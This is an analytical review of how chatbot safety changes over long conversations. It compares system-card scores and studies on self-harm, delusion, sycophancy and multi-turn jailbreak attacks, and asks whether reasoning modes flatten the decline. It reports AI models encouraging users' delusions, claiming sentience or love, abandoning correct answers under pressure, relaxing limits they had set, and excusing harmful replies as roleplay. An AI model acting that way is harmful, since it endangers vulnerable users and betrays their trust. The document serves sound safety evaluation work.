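| | Unsafe, turn 1 | Unsafe, turn 20 | Rise | Ratio |
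|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 |
| Successor A | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 5 |
| Successor B | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 1.25 |
| Successor C | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5 points | 2 |
| Successor D | 1% | 25% | 24 points | 25 |

Successor A starts safer than the older model but deteriorates just as fast, while B has a flatter curve. C is ambiguous because its unsafe rate is lower than the older model's by the same proportion throughout, so the rate rises by fewer points but still doubles. D is safer than the older model at both turns, but its curve is steeper.

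To measure flattening, researchers need at least two points on each curve, from the same conversations scored in the same way:

flattening = [u_old(T) − u_old(1)] − [u_new(T) − u_new(1)]

Here u is the unsafe rate per turn and T is the last turn. The result is 0 points for A, 15 for B, 7.5 for C and −4 for D. A better score on one long-conversation test reflects only u(T), the unsafe rate at the last turn, or something like it.

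### Anthropic's scores on suicide and self-harm

In December 2025 Anthropic compared its 4.5 models with Claude Opus 4.1, its previous top model, on three tests about suicide and self-harm. It ran the tests without the system prompt Claude normally has on claude.ai.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
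| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Replayed conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Anthropic first published 70% for Opus 4.5, then corrected the figure to 91%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the 70% came from an earlier version of the model. (A system card is the safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a new model.) The two versions therefore differed by 21 points on this test.

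The gap between single-message and conversation scores shrank from 41 points for Opus 4.1 to 13 for Opus 4.5, but it doesn't measure how fast either model declines. The single-message score is the share of replies that were appropriate, whereas the conversation score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so each conversation offers several chances to fail. If the conversations had ten turns, a constant, independent 5.6% risk of failure per turn would produce Opus 4.1's conversation score of 56%, and a constant 1.5% risk would produce Opus 4.5's 86%, without either model declining over the conversation.

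The two tests also use different criteria. In conversations, Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, so a first reply could pass the single-message test but fail the conversation test. The conversation score also doesn't show when a failure happened. In some biology conversations, Opus 4.6 gave helpful information in the early turns and only later recognized signs of bad intent. Those conversations count as failures even though the model became safer over time.

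The figures are weak evidence that the decline flattened. Between the two generations, the failure rate on single messages halved, from 2.8% to 1.4%, while the constant per-turn risk implied by the conversation scores fell by nearly three quarters, whatever the number of turns. If the newer model had been safer by the same proportion everywhere, the two would have fallen equally. However, the single-message figures are too unstable to rely on for this comparison, since the February 2026 card gives the same Opus 4.5 a single-message failure rate of 0.44% instead of 1.4%.

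The replay test is more relevant to the slope, because a model that recovers more often from an unsafe reply will have a flatter curve even if it fails for the first time just as often. Suppose a safe reply has a 5% chance of being followed by an unsafe one, and an unsafe reply is followed by a safe one at the rate in the replay test. The long-run share of safe replies is then

recovery rate / (recovery rate + 5%)

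This gives 88% safe replies with Opus 4.1's recovery rate and 95% with Opus 4.5's. If both models started with only safe replies, Opus 4.1 would lose 12 points and Opus 4.5 would lose five. These figures aren't predictions, because the 5% input is invented and Anthropic drew its test conversations from those that users chose to send in as feedback. But they do show that better recovery alone could more than halve a decline.

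Better recovery on one subject doesn't carry over to others. Anthropic ran a similar replay test for sycophancy, in which Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the small Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic says Opus 4.5 scored low because training had reduced its tendency to push back, which users can find excessive. These percentages are hard to interpret because the test wasn't restricted to conversations that had gone wrong. But in simulated conversations of dozens of exchanges, the same three models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions. A model may be much better at avoiding a bad pattern from the start than at correcting one already in the transcript.

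### Why the gap widened again

Anthropic has continued to publish both kinds of self-harm score. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Published | Model | Single messages | Several turns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 41 points |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 13 points |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.6% | 86% | 14 points |
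| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.8% | 82% | 18 points |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% | 46 points |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 36 points |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 30 points |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 39 points |

By September the gap was about as wide as it had been for Opus 4.1. Much of the change probably comes from the test, though the gap alone would suggest that a year of progress had been lost.

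The clearest evidence is Opus 4.6, which Anthropic scored at 82% in February and 64% in April, although the model had not changed. The April score comes from a comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 94%, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. *Section 8*, a set of notes on the card, gives both April scores and attributes Opus 4.6's drop to updated graders, which tested for crisis referral and for concerns about the role the AI takes on.

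The model simulating the user also changed, from Claude Opus 4.1 in the conversations that Anthropic printed in February to Claude Opus 4.6 in the September tests. A more capable model may well apply pressure more skilfully. Anthropic also warns that scores for older models vary between cards because it regularly updates its evaluations.

Chance also adds uncertainty. The margins of error in February were 9 to 12 points, about what 50 conversations would give. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times, so the self-harm test may have had only about five scenarios. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be larger than the stated margins. In September, Fable 5 scored 58% and Mythos 5 scored 54%, although according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Fable and Mythos models of each version are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

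Some of the fall may still be real. Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and it largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. In the September figures, that prompt raised Fable 5's score from 58% to 100% and Fable 5.1's from 60% to 94%. Both gains are larger than the 30-point difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, so a company that builds an app on the model without that prompt can't assume it will behave as it does on claude.ai. The scores don't show whether the prompt's effect weakens as the conversation gets longer.

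Comparisons within a single card are more reliable, because all the models in it face the same version of the test. They mostly show little change from one release to the next:

- **Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6:** Anthropic ran nearly 1,000 conversations with Opus 4.6 in ten risk areas, including weapons and influence operations, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them.
- **Opus 4.8 to Opus 5:** Anthropic described behaviour over several turns as in line with the older model's.
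- **Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1:** Scores were broadly comparable, but the newer model did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts, and their notes on Mythos 5.1 describe a decline within conversations, with the model sometimes relaxing limits it had already set. In an election test, it repeatedly refused to build a list of supporters with fabricated identities, but in one refusal it described how to make one. Anthropic lists maintaining a safety judgement over a long conversation as something it still has to improve. It praised Opus 4.6 more on this point. At turn 5 of a conversation about files for 3D-printed gun parts, Opus 4.6 traced how the user's requests had shifted and refused to suggest even software or online communities. Anthropic picked these examples, though, and didn't count how often either pattern occurred.

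### OpenAI's percentages

A model can change substantially without getting a new name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of responses that met the standards rose from 77% to 91%.

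In a post about the update, OpenAI also made a rare claim about slope. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations it had built, modelled on real situations. In a chart caption, it added that the October version is safer and that its safety "holds up better over long conversations", which is the claim about slope. But the text gives no matching percentage for the August version and doesn't define "long", so the 95% can't be turned into a rate of decline.

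The next update, in May 2026, came with relative gains only. OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It didn't publish the rates before or after. The 50% could mean quite different things:

| Safe responses before | 50% more safe responses | Half as many failures | 50 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
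| 20% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 90% | 80% | Impossible |
| 95% | Impossible | 97.5% | Impossible |

The first reading, 50% more safe responses, seems the most natural. If it is correct, the starting rate was at most 67%, because a 50% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. ChatGPT would then have failed at least a third of these self-harm tests before the update. For harm to others, the same reasoning gives a starting rate of at most 86%. OpenAI chose challenging cases, so these limits don't describe ordinary use. They suggest that the May test was considerably harder than the October one, on which models already scored above 95%.

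A relative gain also doesn't show where in the conversation the model improved. A rise from 40% to 60% could come from safer replies at every turn or only at the end. In OpenAI's scenarios, earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request, so the gain probably came from late replies. If so, and if first replies were no safer than before, the model's safety would decline less over the conversation. Publishing its scores on the opening messages before and after the update would show whether first replies had changed.

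The May update also introduced safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about signs of risk in earlier conversations, meant to address danger that builds up across separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but OpenAI again did not give the starting rates. OpenAI rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without them.

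Safety summaries should help with the problem that Common Sense Media found in Claude, where opening a new chat removed the caution built up in an earlier one. With a summary, the model has context from earlier chats at the first turn of a new one. Tests of GPT-5.5 through the API would presumably miss this effect, because the summaries are a feature of ChatGPT.

### One conversation, three lengths

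Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues came much closer to measuring a slope in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, published in April 2026. They tested five models on the same questions with no earlier conversation, after 50 turns and after 116 turns.

The earlier turns came from a single conversation in the ordinary ChatGPT interface between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. By turn 50, Lee and the chatbot had built a shared theory. By turn 116, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality. The researchers replayed this history to each model and added one new message, such as one in which Lee planned to stop psychiatric medication or cut off his family. They used 12 such messages at all three lengths and four more only at 116 turns.

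Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, including accepting the delusion and adding to it, and on four protective ones, including referral. They didn't know which model had written the reply. The table gives each model's average over all lengths.

| Model | Released | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk (p < 0.001), less safety (p = 0.005) |
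| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk (p = 0.013) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 | More risk, just short of significance (p = 0.052) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety (p = 0.007) |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 | Less risk (p = 0.010), more safety (p < 0.001) |

The same conversation history made some models less safe and others safer, so decline over a long conversation isn't inevitable. GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation got longer, which is hard to explain by a higher overall level of safety alone. A model that was safer than GPT-4o by a fixed proportion would still get worse with length, only by less.

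GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.31 and then 0.15. It denied having emotions or consciousness when asked about its inner life at the start, but after 116 turns it called itself "an emergent mind". Its risk score rose by about 0.015 per turn over the first 50 turns and 0.009 over the next 66. The 0.009 figure may be slightly too high, because the published averages are consistent only if the 116-turn average includes the extra questions written for the full conversation. The significance tests used only the 12 questions that appeared at every length.

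Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 often used the relationship in the transcript to help the user, Lee. They took responsibility for earlier replies, written by GPT-5 Instant, that had encouraged Lee, so that a change of direction would feel less like a betrayal. These models seem to have treated the history as evidence that something was wrong.

Whether newer models decline less may depend on how alarming the conversation history is. Lee's conversation became more extreme as it grew longer, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of extremity. A model that responds well to a man who thinks he can edit reality might still miss a slower, more ordinary decline. The results also come from one invented conversation, with one reply per question. Nicholls and colleagues generated five more replies in two of the test conditions and found them largely consistent, but this check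 covers little of the data. The raters could also see how much history preceded each reply.

GPT-5.4 is a reason for caution because it is newer than GPT-5.2, yet in DelusionEval it behaved worse with longer histories from real chat logs. Length doesn't explain the disagreement, since 116 turns is about 232 messages and the DelusionEval histories went up to 400. The results may differ because Nicholls and colleagues wrote their final messages to be clinically worrying, while many real messages are less obviously so. Running both models on both sets of histories would test this.

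The study offers limited evidence of a trend across generations, because only the GPT family appears in it twice. Its comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 agrees with the ChatGPT tests by Kirgis and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's referrals peaked early and GPT-5's peaked late. But longer histories had opposite effects on Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out within a week of one another, so the developer's training evidently matters more than the release date.

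### Newer releases that were no safer

Even the level of safety hasn't improved steadily. Moore and colleagues replayed the short DelusionEval windows to several releases from the same companies. Delusional behaviour appeared in 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, about 50% of those from the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Sycophancy rose from about 21% for GPT-4 Turbo to 35.5% for GPT-4o, then fell back to about 21% for GPT-5.4. Whether sycophancy appears to have improved therefore depends on which older model GPT-5.4 is compared with.

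The rate of discouraging harm rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 63.2% for GPT-5.4. However, relationship behaviour, such as declaring love or friendship, was about twice as common in Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as in the older Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Haiku is also a much smaller model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a newer generation. The main comparisons across releases and sizes kept the same direction when Moore and colleagues left out any one of the 18 participants.

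None of these figures is a slope, because Moore and colleagues lengthened the history only for GPT-5.4.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between companies in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. Their study for FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade someone of harmful positions on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Gemini had become worse, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the test without a jailbreak. These results also show how much models comply overall, not how their compliance changes over a conversation.

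Results are also mixed for failure rates over whole conversations, which depend on both how safe a model is at the start and how steeply it declines. In the ten-turn attacks by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash failed less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Qwen3-Omni failed more often than Qwen2.5-Omni. In Cisco's longer attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse than Opus 4.5.

### Results by turn for the newest models

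Published results by conversation length exist for only a few of the newest models. The medication test covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.3, DelusionEval covers GPT-5.4, *CompanionSafe* covers GPT-5.6 Luna, and *FIGS* covers Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3.

These studies can't be combined to show a trend across generations, because they measure different behaviours and hardly any model appears in more than one. None of them tested the GPT-6 series, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. For Claude Opus 5 and the Fable 5 series up to 5.1, Anthropic's September card gives only one score per conversation, which doesn't show how safety changes within it.

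Anthropic already runs several generations through the same scenarios for each system card, so to produce proper curves it would only need to grade every reply separately and publish the scores by turn. Replaying identical histories to each generation would be even better. With about 50 conversations per subject, the margin of error at any one turn would be as much as 14 points, which is small enough to detect a change like the one between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 but not the small differences between more recent releases.

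## Whether reasoning before answering flattens the curve

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, so part of the improvement between generations might come from that and not from better safety training. The argument that reasoning should flatten a safety decline curve has four steps:

1. Reasoning helps the model recall what the user said earlier.
2. It helps the model recognize a pattern in those messages, such as a series of requests leading towards something harmful.
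3. The model can then apply its rules afresh at every turn instead of continuing in the direction of its previous replies.
4. The final reply follows the reasoning.

There is good evidence that reasoning improves recall. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of how well models keep track of a conversation, all five model families with a reasoning switch scored 7.1 to 14.0 points higher with it on. The gains were smallest on tasks that required the model to hold back from acting, which is probably the skill closest to refusing.

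Reasoning also seems to help models recognize what a user wants. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), another test of long conversations, reasoning raised Gemma 4 models' accuracy at identifying a user's unstated aims by 47 to 50 points but hardly changed their empathy scores. The arithmetic experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives some support to the idea that reasoning helps models apply rules afresh, because earlier errors in the history no longer lowered accuracy in models that reason before answering.

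In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked Qwen3-32B factual questions and then challenged its answers eight times, in shuffled order and without new evidence. With reasoning off, the model abandoned a correct answer on 30.1% of questions in one set and 37.1% in another. With reasoning on, it did so on 12.0% and 17.5%. But in about half of the first failures with reasoning on, the model still reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave a wrong one in its reply. In one case, after the user asked only "Are you sure?", the model confirmed answer C in its reasoning and then replied D.

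With reasoning on, about half of the remaining failures on the first set had correct working but a wrong answer, mainly because reasoning removed most of the other failures. Failures with correct working rose only from about 4% of questions to 6%, while failures with wrong or unclear working fell from about 26% to 6%.

### Reasoning as an excuse

Reasoning can also lead a model to a harmful reply. Moore and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Qwen3.5-397B wrote during their replays of real conversations, and found that it frequently justified harmful replies as creative writing, metaphor or roleplay. One user wanted to travel the world encouraging people to honour their AI's autonomy. The model wrote in its reasoning that she was attributing sentience to it and that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense. It then reasoned that within the story it was alive through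 her love, and told her that this was the mission it was born for.

Recall and recognition both worked here. The model cited the long-running romantic exchange as a reason to treat the conversation as fiction. If a model can use shared history as an excuse, reasoning could make the curve steeper, because the excuse becomes more convincing as the history gets longer.

A more general objection is that visible reasoning may have little influence on refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models on single harmful and harmless prompts. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activity at the first word of its thinking could predict whether it would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. After the first fifth of the thinking, the outcome rarely changed. For 70% to 97% of prompts, the majority outcome was the same with reasoning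 on or off. With reasoning on, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B moved the other way.

An early prediction can be accurate simply because many prompts are easy to classify, so its accuracy doesn't prove that reasoning is useless. If reasoning changes the outcome for even 10% of prompts, the effect could add up over a conversation in which the model has to refuse ten times. Still, these results weaken the assumption that more reasoning leads to more careful decisions.

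Other single-message tests that switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models often found that it made them less safe:

- In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, though the smallest of these increases could be due to chance.
- *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports more harmful answers with reasoning on at every size, using 2,000 harmful queries.
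- In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made mid-sized models safer but increased risk in the smallest and largest.

These tests measure the level of safety, not the slope.

### Why the model has to stay the same

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in age and training as well, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models with eight challenges to their correct answers. Eight of the nine were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest initial accuracy of the group. But GPT-4o is older than all nine, so any of the other eight might have been more consistent than GPT-4o even with reasoning off.

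The same paper describes "reasoning fatigue", a supposed decline in reasoning quality in later rounds. But for every model, it reports exactly as many cases of fatigue as conversations in which the answer switched between right and wrong at least three times. Those switches needn't occur mainly in the late rounds, so the counts aren't evidence of fatigue.

Comparisons across models also disagree. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 held their positions longer than the others, with o3-mini lasting 4.97 out of five turns in debates. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions. Some reasoning models drifted strongly from their usual persona and some barely drifted, and the same was true of non-reasoning models. Salmani and Lewis found a steep decline in GPT-OSS-20B, which is built to reason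 before it answers.

Comparing one model with reasoning on and off removes most of these differences. It may not remove all of them, because a developer can do more of its safety training in one mode than in the other. The comparison would then still describe the two settings correctly, but the reasoning itself might not be the cause of any gap between them.

### Grok 4.1 Fast under attack

The largest difference between having reasoning on and off comes from Cisco's tests, in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The last column is calculated from Conley and Chang's published attack success rates.

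| Grok 4.1 Fast | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 34.2% | 24.0% | −10 points | 30% |
| Longer attacks | 88.3% | 43.5% | −45 points | 51% |

A gap of 45 points is too large to be due to chance. The roughly 466 longer attacks on each setting fall into about 97 groups, so they aren't fully independent, but even 97 independent attacks would give a margin of error of at most about ten points. Grok still wasn't safe with reasoning on. Its rate was the third highest of the 15 that Conley and Chang reported, behind Gemini 3 Pro and Grok with reasoning off.

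The drop on single messages suggests that the level of safety improved. If Grok's risk had been constant from turn to turn and reasoning had cut it by the same 30% at every turn, the success rate of attacks lasting five to ten turns would have fallen from 88.3% to between 75% and 77%. It actually fell to 43.5%, so reasoning helped much more in the longer attacks than the single-message result would predict.

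A flatter slope would produce this pattern, but so would a difference between the prompts. If reasoning helps more against the persuasion in the longer attacks than against the tricks of wording in the single messages, it could have lowered the risk in the longer attacks by the same large proportion at every turn, including the first. Success rates by turn would distinguish the two explanations, but Conley and Chang didn't publish them.

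Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, found a similar gap in multi-turn attack success between Kimi K2 (97%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (42%). These are separate models that share an architecture but may differ in training.

### GPT-5.4 in delusional conversations

Reasoning made far less difference when Moore and colleagues replayed short stretches of real conversations to GPT-5.4. High reasoning changed the rate of delusional behaviour by −2.6 points (95% interval −5.5 to 0.4) and that of relationship behaviour by −2.3 points (−4.3 to 0.0). Moore and colleagues don't consider either change distinguishable from zero. The effects on sycophancy and the harm-related behaviours weren't distinguishable from zero either.

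GPT-5.4 had less room to improve than Grok, since only 15.6% of its replies were delusional with reasoning off. But halving that rate would have meant a drop of 7.8 points, which is outside the interval, so reasoning had a smaller effect on GPT-5.4 than on Grok even in relative terms. Reasoning also can't explain GPT-5.4's large improvement over GPT-4o on delusional behaviour, because that comparison used GPT-5.4 with reasoning off.

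The results for individual behaviours are more varied than the averages.

| Share of GPT-5.4's replies | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claims abilities it doesn't have | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Claims or implies sentience | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| Uses metaphysical themes | 41.1% | 39.5% |
| Discourages self-harm | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Discourages violence | 51.0% | 47.9% |

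The largest relative drop was in false claims about the chatbot's own abilities, which a model can check against the information it has about itself. Each figure comes from one reply per message, so the smaller differences may well be noise.

Moore and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning in Qwen3.5-397B and found little change. This is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than it seems, because Qwen apparently wrote about as much at the low setting as at the high one. Their usage figures list about 13 million output tokens for each. They also didn't test Qwen with reasoning off.

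### Clear requests and shared stories

The Grok and GPT-5.4 results could both be right, because the two tests measure different abilities. In Cisco's attacks, the attacker wants specific content that the model's rules forbid. A model that checks what it is about to provide has a good chance of detecting this, even when the request is disguised. The delusional conversations often contain no request to refuse. The user says "I love you" or asks what comes next in the story, and the model has to recognize that an affectionate or imaginative reply would harm this user. Reasoning about the rules might not help much if no rule clearly applies, and the Qwen example shows how easily a model can find a rule that permits the reply.

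This explanation fits the self-harm result poorly. Discouraging self-harm is one of a chatbot's clearest duties, yet high reasoning raised GPT-5.4's rate by only about one point.

The way the tests build a conversation probably matters too. Grok's replies stayed in the conversation, so a refusal at turn 2 gave the attacker less material to use at turn 3, and a modest improvement per reply could grow into a large one. GPT-5.4 was tested on replays, where each new message came with the original chatbot's answers instead of GPT-5.4's own, so its refusals couldn't affect later turns. Reasoning might therefore help GPT-5.4 more in a live conversation and help Grok less in a replay. The two models also come from different companies, and nobody seems to have run both through both tests.

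### No curve for both settings

No published study appears to plot safety against turn count for the same model with reasoning on and off. The closest is *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, which concerns factual answers. With reasoning on only, Li and colleagues plotted how often Qwen3-32B reasoned correctly but answered wrongly in each round. These failures appeared at the first challenge and continued through the eighth, and no single round triggered them. Because Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the challenges and released the conversations, anyone could now plot the curves with reasoning on and off and see whether the gap between them widens.

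For safety, the obvious first step is to repeat DelusionEval's depth test with high reasoning. Moore and colleagues ran that test on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and tried high reasoning only on the short windows, where better recall helps least. The new run would show whether the small benefit of reasoning grows or disappears over 400 messages. If reasoning mainly helps the model remember and recognize what has happened, the curves with and without reasoning should move apart as the history gets longer. If it mainly helps the model make excuses, they should converge or even cross.

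## How far the published curves can be compared

Two safety decline curves are comparable if the models explain the difference between them. Suppose one study tests model A under conditions c1 and another tests model B under conditions c2. The gap between their unsafe rates at turn t has two parts:

u(A, c1, t) − u(B, c2, t) = [u(A, c1, t) − u(B, c1, t)] + [u(B, c1, t) − u(B, c2, t)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models under the same conditions. The second is how much model B's rate changes when the conditions change. We can use the two studies to compare the models only if the second bracket is zero or someone has measured it.

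Slopes can be compared under slightly looser conditions than scores at a single turn, because a test that is harsher by the same number of points at every turn leaves the difference between the first and last turns unchanged. But few differences between tests are that uniform. A more insistent user, for example, will usually affect the tenth reply more than the first.

Seven conditions have to match:

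- the outcome, meaning what counts as unsafe
- the unit, meaning whether length is in messages or turns, and whether the rate is per reply, per attack or per conversation
- the user, including what the user wants and whether the messages react to the model
- the stopping rule
- the judge, including how much of the conversation it reads
- the model's version and settings
- the starting point, which may be a new conversation or a history that another model wrote

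Simulated users are hard to hold constant because they fail in ways that depend on the conversation. In Sheoran and Hao's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the attacker and refused to write 8% of the second messages and 54% of the fourth. Owiredu-Ashley lost three attacks the same way, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks than the other models and looked somewhat more resistant than it was.

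Results also depend on what the user talks about. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same distressed people with and without a delusional belief. The six models tested recognized the distress about equally often in both versions, but pointed the user towards help up to 4.5 times less often when a delusion was involved.

In those conversations, the user's distress also rose on one of three fixed schedules set by Aquilina and colleagues, all of which placed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others in the last four of 16 turns. A change in the model's responses at turn 13 could therefore come from the conversation's length or from the new subject. The two are easier to separate earlier, when the schedules differed. At turn 9, for example, some users were mildly distressed and others moderately.

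### GPT-5.4 in three tests

Three of the tests described so far give very different failure rates for GPT-5.4. The model is the same in all three, so the first bracket is zero and the whole gap comes from the conditions.

| | Medication test | Cisco's attacks | DelusionEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's result | 74.2% | 24.7% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe means | Usable guidance for self-treatment | Content the attacker wanted | Average of four delusional behaviours |
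| Counted per | Conversation of three turns | Attack | Reply |
| User | Scripted patient | Attacker that adapts | Real messages from people who reported harm |
| Context | New conversation | About five attacks per conversation | Up to 20 messages, with replies mostly by GPT-4o |

The difference in units alone could explain the gap between the first two results. Conley and Chang ran 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation, and 24.7% of the attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the share of conversations with at least one success would be 1 − 0.753^4.8, or about 74%, which is almost exactly the result of the medication test. The match is a coincidence, since the two tests measure different things, and the true share is probably lower because successes are likely to cluster in the same conversations.

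DelusionEval reports the percentage of single replies that are unsafe. In the medication test, 47.4% of GPT-5.4's replies were unsafe, so the difference in counting unit accounts for about 27 of the 59 percentage points between that test's reported 74.2% and DelusionEval's 15.6%.

Much of the remaining difference may come from the outcome each test measured. The 15.6% combines behaviours with very different rates. GPT-5.4 used metaphysical themes in 41.1% of the relevant replies and endorsed a delusion in only 1.2%. It would look almost as unsafe as in the medication test if Moore and colleagues had reported only metaphysical themes, and almost entirely safe if they had reported only endorsement.

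Cisco's result and DelusionEval's differ by only nine points, but this doesn't mean that the two tests agree, because Cisco reports a rate per attack and DelusionEval a rate per reply, for unrelated kinds of harm.

Even within the medication test, GPT-5.4's result depends on choices unrelated to the model's training. Its unsafe rate rises from 74.2% to 87.4% if leaky replies count as unsafe. In the earlier run by Jamil and Schmitt, where settings varied between models, the rate was 89.6%. The settings also affected the slope. GPT-5.4's unsafe rate rose by 58 points from turn 1 to turn 2 in the earlier run and by 45 points in the later one. The reasoning setting made an even larger difference for Grok 4.1 Fast, and Cisco knows of no public benchmark or model card that captures an effect of that size.

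### The other main studies

The other main studies differ from these three, and from one another, on almost every condition.

| Study | Unsafe means | User | Starts from | Ends | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmani and Lewis | Harmful medical or weapons content | Copy of the tested model | New conversation | After 6 or 51 replies | Llama Guard 4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Breach of rules for emotional support | Simulated patient | New conversation | At first breach or turn 20 | GPT-5.2 |
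| Owiredu-Ashley | Detailed or full compliance | Attacker model | New conversation | At first failure, after two attacker refusals in a row, or at round 10 | Three models |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Points for harmful behaviours | Simulated trusting user | New conversation | After turn 20 | Two people and GPT-5 |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Score for risky behaviours | Researcher playing one man | History of 0, 50 or 116 turns | After one reply | People |
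| Aquilina and colleagues | Confirming delusions, enabling harm or not referring | Simulated user on a schedule | New conversation | After turn 16 | Qwen3-30B |
| Liao, Lim and colleagues | Harmful behaviours towards suicidal users | Simulated user | New conversation | After turn 20 | GPT-5.4 |

The table has no column for settings because they can differ between models in the same study. In DelusionEval, for example, the GPT models in the main comparison ran without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro with minimal reasoning and the Qwen models with low reasoning.

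### Judge error

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the medication test, the labels from GPT-4o, the judge, had a kappa of 0.895 with the physicians' final labels. The two physicians' labels had a kappa of 0.858 with each other before they discussed their disagreements, so GPT-4o's agreement with the final labels was about as high as could be expected.

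Moore and colleagues report a kappa of 0.566 for DelusionEval, but this figure seems to come from a different judge than GPT-5.1, which scored the replies in the study. In the appendix, GPT-5.1 gets 0.509 on the 16 behaviours and Gemini 3 Flash gets 0.562. GPT-5.1 still matched the human labels slightly more often than Gemini (79.8% against 77.9%), which is possible because kappa also depends on how often each judge uses each label. Part of the gap between these kappas and 0.895 must come from the task, since a drug name is easier to recognize than a claim of unique connection.

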